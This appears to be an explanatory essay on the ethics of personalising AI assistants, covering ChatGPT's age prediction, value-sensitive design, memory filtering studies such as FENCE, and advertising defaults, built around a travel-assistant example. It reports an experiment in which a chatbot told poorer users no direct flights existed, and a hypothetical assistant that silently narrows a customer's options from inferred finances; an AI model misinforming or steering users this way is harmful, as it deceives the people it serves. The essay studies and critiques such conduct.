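OpenAI sends an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to anyone it moves from the adult version to the teenage one. Users can also see their age category in the settings, so the company does display this inference. But they can't correct it by typing in their age, since a 15-year-old could type in an adult's age. They have to prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an official identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the document, and it stops predicting users' ages once they have verified them.

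In January OpenAI promised that misjudged users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November it was warning on its help page that verification was not available on every account, although adults reclassified by an updated prediction could verify at any time. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction. TechRadar describes some adults who complained that the appeal itself invades their privacy, and it does require more sensitive data than the prediction. Altman had already acknowledged that asking adults for an ID is a "privacy compromise", but called it a "worthy tradeoff".

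#### The four methods applied

**Weighing.** Let p be the estimated probability that a user is a minor, M the harm that the teenage version would prevent if she is one, and A the harm it would do if she is an adult. The teenage version is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)A, which means p > A / (A + M).

If M is nine times A, the threshold is a 10% chance that the user is a minor, so a user who is 85% likely to be an adult, and 15% likely to be a minor, still gets the teenage version. OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases implies a similarly low threshold. The rule can't rank safety strictly above everything else, because almost any account might belong to a minor, and almost everyone would then get the teenage version.

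The calculation also depends on whether the protections work. If they prevent only half the intended harm, M falls by half and the threshold rises to 0.18. The failed alerts in the Common Sense Media tests are therefore a reason to doubt the calculation as well as the product. OpenAI could lower the threshold to catch more minors, but it would then treat more adults as minors for the sake of protections that may not work.

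One way to settle a conflict between values is to set a minimum standard for each. For a system that estimates users' ages, a regulator could require that it miss no more than 5% of minors, mistake no more than 2% of adults for minors, and give every misjudged adult a working appeal. Current technology might be unable to meet both limits, which would be useful to know. Enforcing these limits would require regular figures for both kinds of error, preferably broken down by group, because an average could hide that the system mostly misjudges newcomers or people who work at night.

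**Redefinition.** OpenAI could apply a protection to everyone, without needing to know their ages, wherever it would suit adults too. Few adults would lose much if the chatbot reminded them to take breaks or stopped implying that it has feelings. The method doesn't work for everything, because Altman wants to let adults flirt with the chatbot or get help with a story that depicts a suicide, but would refuse both to teenagers.

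Using Persona is already a partial way round the conflict, because OpenAI learns a user's age without seeing her passport. Persona could also send OpenAI a yes or no instead of a date of birth, since that is all OpenAI needs to choose between two versions of ChatGPT. The user would still have to show her face or documents to another company, so she would lose less privacy, but still some.

Of these methods, redefinition should come first, because each protection that applies to everyone removes a reason to guess ages. Better verification would then make the remaining mistakes easier to correct. Minimums should guarantee adults a working appeal and limit how many minors the system misses. Only the choice of threshold within those limits requires a trade-off, and OpenAI should not make that choice alone. It loses advertising revenue when it puts an adult in the teenage version, but may show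 advertisements to a teenager it mistakes for an adult, so it has a commercial reason to correct the first error sooner than the second.

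## Turning the values into design decisions

After a company has decided which value comes first, someone still has to turn that decision into software. Instructions like "put safety ahead of privacy" or "be fair to Ruth" are too vague for an engineer to build from. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, is the best-known method for turning such instructions into something an engineer can build and test.

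### From a value to a test

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses privacy to show how a value can be turned into design requirements. The people affected first interpret privacy as norms, which are properties the system should have, such as informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to erase data. They then turn each norm into a requirement. For informed consent, the requirement might be that the system processes no personal data until the user opts in.

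For Ruth's list of flights, the steps might look like this:

- Value: fairness.
- Norm: a guess about a customer's money never reduces her choice of flights.
- Requirement: the software displays every flight the airlines return for her route and dates, and the language model may only change the order.
- Test: rerun past requests without the guess and check that no flight appears or disappears.

This requirement is safer than instructing the model to be fair, because the model might not follow the instruction. Ordinary software displays the list, so the model can't remove a flight from it. The search sent to the airlines must also contain only what Ruth asked for, because extra criteria could exclude flights before the software receives the list.

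Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) note in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* that value-sensitive design originally lacked a concrete procedure for deriving requirements, which van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements supplied. A team can also work up this hierarchy from an existing feature by asking what the feature is for. If the travel agency's only reason for the €120 price limit is that it raises bookings, the limit does nothing for customers.

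Designers should also state how each step serves the one above. Displaying the full list is a means to fairness, while keeping a log only enables it, because a log doesn't lengthen any customer's list. An agency that confuses the two may think it has treated customers fairly when it has only kept a record of their treatment.

Teams using the method identify the people and values at stake, study what those people need, and build and evaluate prototypes. Work on any one of these can lead the team to revisit the others. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, a 2023 proposal for chatbots, the design team pairs imagined situations with things the technology can do and derives requirements from the pairs. If the agency had considered a scenario about a customer whose brother is in debt, it might have noticed Ruth's problem before launch.

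The method can also show that a person should keep part of a task. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a university that wants software to choose students' courses. Software may match courses to grades well, but a human adviser also encourages students to explore unfamiliar subjects and supports them when they are anxious.

### Whether the method answers Mittelstadt

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that agreement on principles settles much less than it seems to. Medicine also relies on a few broad principles, but doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests. They also have long-established professional norms, tested ways of applying principles, and bodies that can punish misconduct. AI developers largely lack all of these.

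He adds that a word like "fairness" has several reasonable meanings, so people can agree on it while wanting different systems. Nobody can deduce a requirement from the word alone, and each step from value to requirement needs its own justification. Even if Ruth and the agency both support fairness, it does not follow that she should see all fourteen flights.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven accept that the steps are not deductions, but they reply that writing them down shows people exactly where they disagree. If the agency interprets fairness as lists of equal average length and Ruth interprets it as a full list for everyone, they can argue about those two norms instead of about whether the agency is fair.

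This partly supplies the method that Mittelstadt found missing, but there is little evidence that it works. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) notes that value-sensitive design has led to an IEEE engineering standard, but cites a systematic review that found only two studies of how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) adds that teams must redo the work for each application, that the work takes considerable expertise and that the results may vary.

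The method does not make the agency put customers first. Its managers can run the workshop well and still keep the price limit because it sells tickets. Mittelstadt thinks regulation that gives developers clear duties towards users would change this. European law now includes some duties of this kind, but none as broad as a doctor's duty to a patient.

### Who sets the limits of personalisation

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose three tiers of rules for how far a language model may adapt to its users. In the top tier, the model's developer must implement restrictions that follow from the law, such as a ban on terrorist content. In the middle tier, the developer or the company offering the product adds its own restrictions or requirements, such as a requirement to present several views on whether to legalise cannabis. Users decide the rest, such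 as the tone of the answers, but no tier may override a higher one.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the user's freedom as an overlap:

user's choices = what the model can do ∩ what the law permits ∩ what the company allows.

The tiers work better for harmful content than for cases like Ruth's. The short list may be legal and the agency allows it, so it could pass both upper tiers. But the bottom tier is for answers the user wants, and Ruth never asked for fewer flights. An inferred preference should therefore count as a decision the company made and has to defend.

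Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no full principle for sorting rules into tiers, beyond placing illegal content at the top. One reasonable principle would be to take a decision away from the user if she can't see its effects or if it affects somebody else. Ruth could then choose a blunt tone for herself, but the agency would need a rule about storing information on her brother's debts.

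### What should stay the same for everyone

Facts and safety information are the strongest candidates for being kept the same for all users. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot told poorer users that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, which misinformed them rather than adapting to them.

However, a true answer can depend on the person. Whether Ruth needs a visa depends on her passport, and a traveller with asthma may need an extra warning about air quality. The assistant should therefore change a factual answer only if something the user has stated changes what is true for her. It may add warnings that apply to a particular user, but it should not drop one because she seems experienced.

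The main objection to a single standard is that it imposes one group's values on everybody. Kirk and colleagues call this "value-monism" and point out that companies have often trained models on the judgements of fewer than 100 paid workers. They cite an early OpenAI system, WebGPT, that described weddings in mainly Western terms. If every user got that answer, the system would treat them all alike but represent many of them badly.

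The objection is convincing for customs and political values, but not for facts such as the time it takes to change planes in Madrid. Many questions involve both values and facts. If Ruth asks whether a neighbourhood is safe at night, the system should give her the same crime figures as Colin, but each can decide how much risk to accept.

### What to remember

In *What should AI forget*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 chatbot users in the United States about things they had shared and later wanted forgotten. They sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. Some, such as health and ethnicity, already have special protection in European law. Others include loneliness, low self-esteem and conflicts with colleagues. Context also matters within a category. For example, a user may be happy for a chatbot to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another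 job.

The researchers then built FENCE, a filter between the conversation and the memory, which works as follows:

1. The user chooses which categories to protect. All 15 are selected at first.
2. A language model checks each message for those categories.
3. If it finds one, the system keeps the whole conversation out of memory. It also deletes the conversation after 24 hours, unless the user has set a limit of three days or a week.
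4. A banner names the category, and the user can keep the conversation in her history or let it into memory.

FENCE would probably have prevented most of Ruth's problem. Her question about debts is financial information, so the assistant would not have stored it. In the agency's reruns without that memory, the list was short only 8 times out of 50. Her question about overnight coaches fits none of the categories, so the assistant would still have stored it.

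Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages. The most sensitive, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the category matches the researchers had identified, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. Sensitive information is probably rarer in ordinary conversations than in this test, so a larger share of reported matches could be wrong in practice.

Xu and colleagues defend a cautious default, arguing that users can restore something forgotten more easily than they can undo an unwanted memory. This is usually true, but a user who has mentioned a nut allergy may assume the assistant remembers it. Xu and colleagues recognise that users may want to keep such facts, and the assistant should ask before discarding one.

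Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory controls, and 12 found its behaviour easier to understand. They also rated it more usable and trustworthy, but it did not significantly reduce their mental effort. Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger protection did not make the system less useful to participants. A one-hour session is weak evidence for this, because the benefits of memory appear mostly in later conversations. One participant objected to excluding a whole conversation, since a long one may contain months of unrelated work.

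### When to ignore, forbid and forget

Models often use memories that have nothing to do with the question, even when prompted to check whether they are relevant. The agency could instead assign each memory a purpose, so that the software retrieves the note about Ruth's asthma for insurance questions but not for restaurant bookings. This prevents the model from misusing the facts that are withheld, but it will also miss some useful connections.

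A model can still draw new inferences when its memory is filtered, but the agency can forbid the system to store or act on them. Estimates of a customer's income, distress or urgency should not affect which flights she sees, what she pays or which advertisements appear. Auditors can test this with paired accounts, regardless of what the model has inferred.

Stored facts should also expire when their purpose ends. Ruth's home airport can stay until she changes it, but her budget for the Lisbon trip should expire when she gets home. The agency may need to keep a log for longer in case she complains, but the assistant should have no access to it.

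Users also need proof that the system has forgotten something. One participant in Xu and colleagues' study asked a chatbot to forget a phone number, received confirmation and then tested it by asking for the number. The chatbot replied that it did not know, but the participant did not believe it because the number was still visible in the chat. Xu and colleagues recommend a record made by the system, not the model, that shows what triggered a rule, which rule applied and what the memory now contains.

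### Defaults and unpersonalised modes in current products

According to Xu and colleagues, in August 2026 Anthropic introduced a default setting that keeps topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity out of its chatbot Claude's memory. The listed topics do not include loneliness or a job search. Anthropic also began sharing Claude's memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for broader tasks, so a remark in a chat can influence other work. OpenAI, by contrast, warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory and suggests an unpersonalised temporary chat for users who want to avoid this.

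A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories but may use existing ones. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before their first message and can't change this later. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, temporary chats did not use it. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported the change in late August 2026. Someone who learned the old rule could now get a personalised answer without expecting one.

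Google's *Personal Intelligence* page describes Gemini's personalisation as optional, but as of March 2026 Google turned it on by default in every new chat for users who had the feature. They could turn it off during a conversation, although Gemini could still draw on what they had already written there. They could also regenerate an answer without personalisation. This option is the most useful for someone like Ruth, because she could compare the two answers even if she had suspected nothing beforehand. The travel assistant could offer the same comparison with a button beside each list.

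An unpersonalised mode may still use some information about the user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even in such a mode. This exception is reasonable if it helps someone in danger, but the company should state it next to the switch.

ChatGPT can also list sources, such as a past chat or a saved memory, below an answer, and users can mark a source as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. The list also does not show what the answer would have been without a particular source.

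### Whether advertising may use the profile

OpenAI shows no advertisements to users on its Plus, Pro or Business plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* shows that users who do see advertisements have one switch for personalising them and another for letting them use past chats and memory. With personalisation off, OpenAI still uses the current conversation to select advertisements. If Ruth asked for help with debts, she might see a loan advertisement whatever her settings.

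Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which users choose whether ads may draw on their activity. If they decline, OpenAI uses the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type. Asking users clearly is better than burying a default in the settings. Users on the free plan can also avoid ads entirely by accepting fewer daily messages. But poorer users may be less able to pay for an ad-free plan or give up messages, so privacy could depend partly on income.

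OpenAI promises that its answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" and that advertisements do not influence them. The first promise states a value, and nobody can test it until OpenAI explains what "helpful" means. The second is close to a testable requirement. An auditor could ask the chatbot the same questions before and during an advertising campaign and check whether it recommends the advertiser's products more often during the campaign.

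### How many people use the controls

Settings protect few people if users can't find them. Xu and colleagues gave their 15 participants a chatbot with ordinary memory controls and asked them to imagine they didn't want it to keep something they had told it. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information or stop retaining it, and two deleted the conversation.

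If the participants were a random sample, the true share of users who would find the page could be from about 4% to 48%. But all the participants used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something, so other users may well do worse. The study tested whether people could find a control in a prototype and didn't measure how many use one in daily life.

People seem more willing to make choices when the system asks them directly. FENCE started with all 15 categories selected, and only four participants kept them all. The researchers had asked them to choose, so this does not show what people would do at home. But it suggests the agency should ask about memory during setup and choose defaults that protect customers who never open the settings.

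### Requirements for the travel assistant

Torkamaan and colleagues want clearly identifiable people to be responsible for explaining and fixing mistakes. The table therefore names roles at the agency, which remains answerable to customers even if a supplier caused the fault. The table also adds privacy, honesty and autonomy to the three main values. Its numbers are examples, and the agency should agree on the actual figures with its customers and regulator.

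| Value | Requirement | Test | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A line beside each list names any memory or inference that affected it | Compare the line with the log for 500 random lists, then rerun them without the named item | Product manager |
| Fairness | Every customer sees all flights that match her request, and inferences change only the order | Rerun 10,000 past requests without inferences; no flight may appear or disappear | Product manager |
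| Accountability | Staff can reconstruct any list from the past year and explain it within 14 days | An outside auditor files complaints from test accounts and checks the replies | Managing director |
| Privacy | Financial difficulties, health and facts about other people stay out of memory unless the customer chooses to save them; trip details expire after the trip | Enter such facts in test accounts, then search the memory immediately and after the expiry date | Data protection officer, who can demand repairs from the memory provider |
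| Honesty | Facts and warnings change only if something the customer has stated changes what is true for her | Ask 200 questions with known answers from accounts with different profiles and opinions | Product manager, with an explanation from the model's developer |
| Autonomy | One button shows the answer without the profile, and advertisements use only the current request | Ask 50 new customers to find the button, and compare advertisements across paired accounts | Head of sales |
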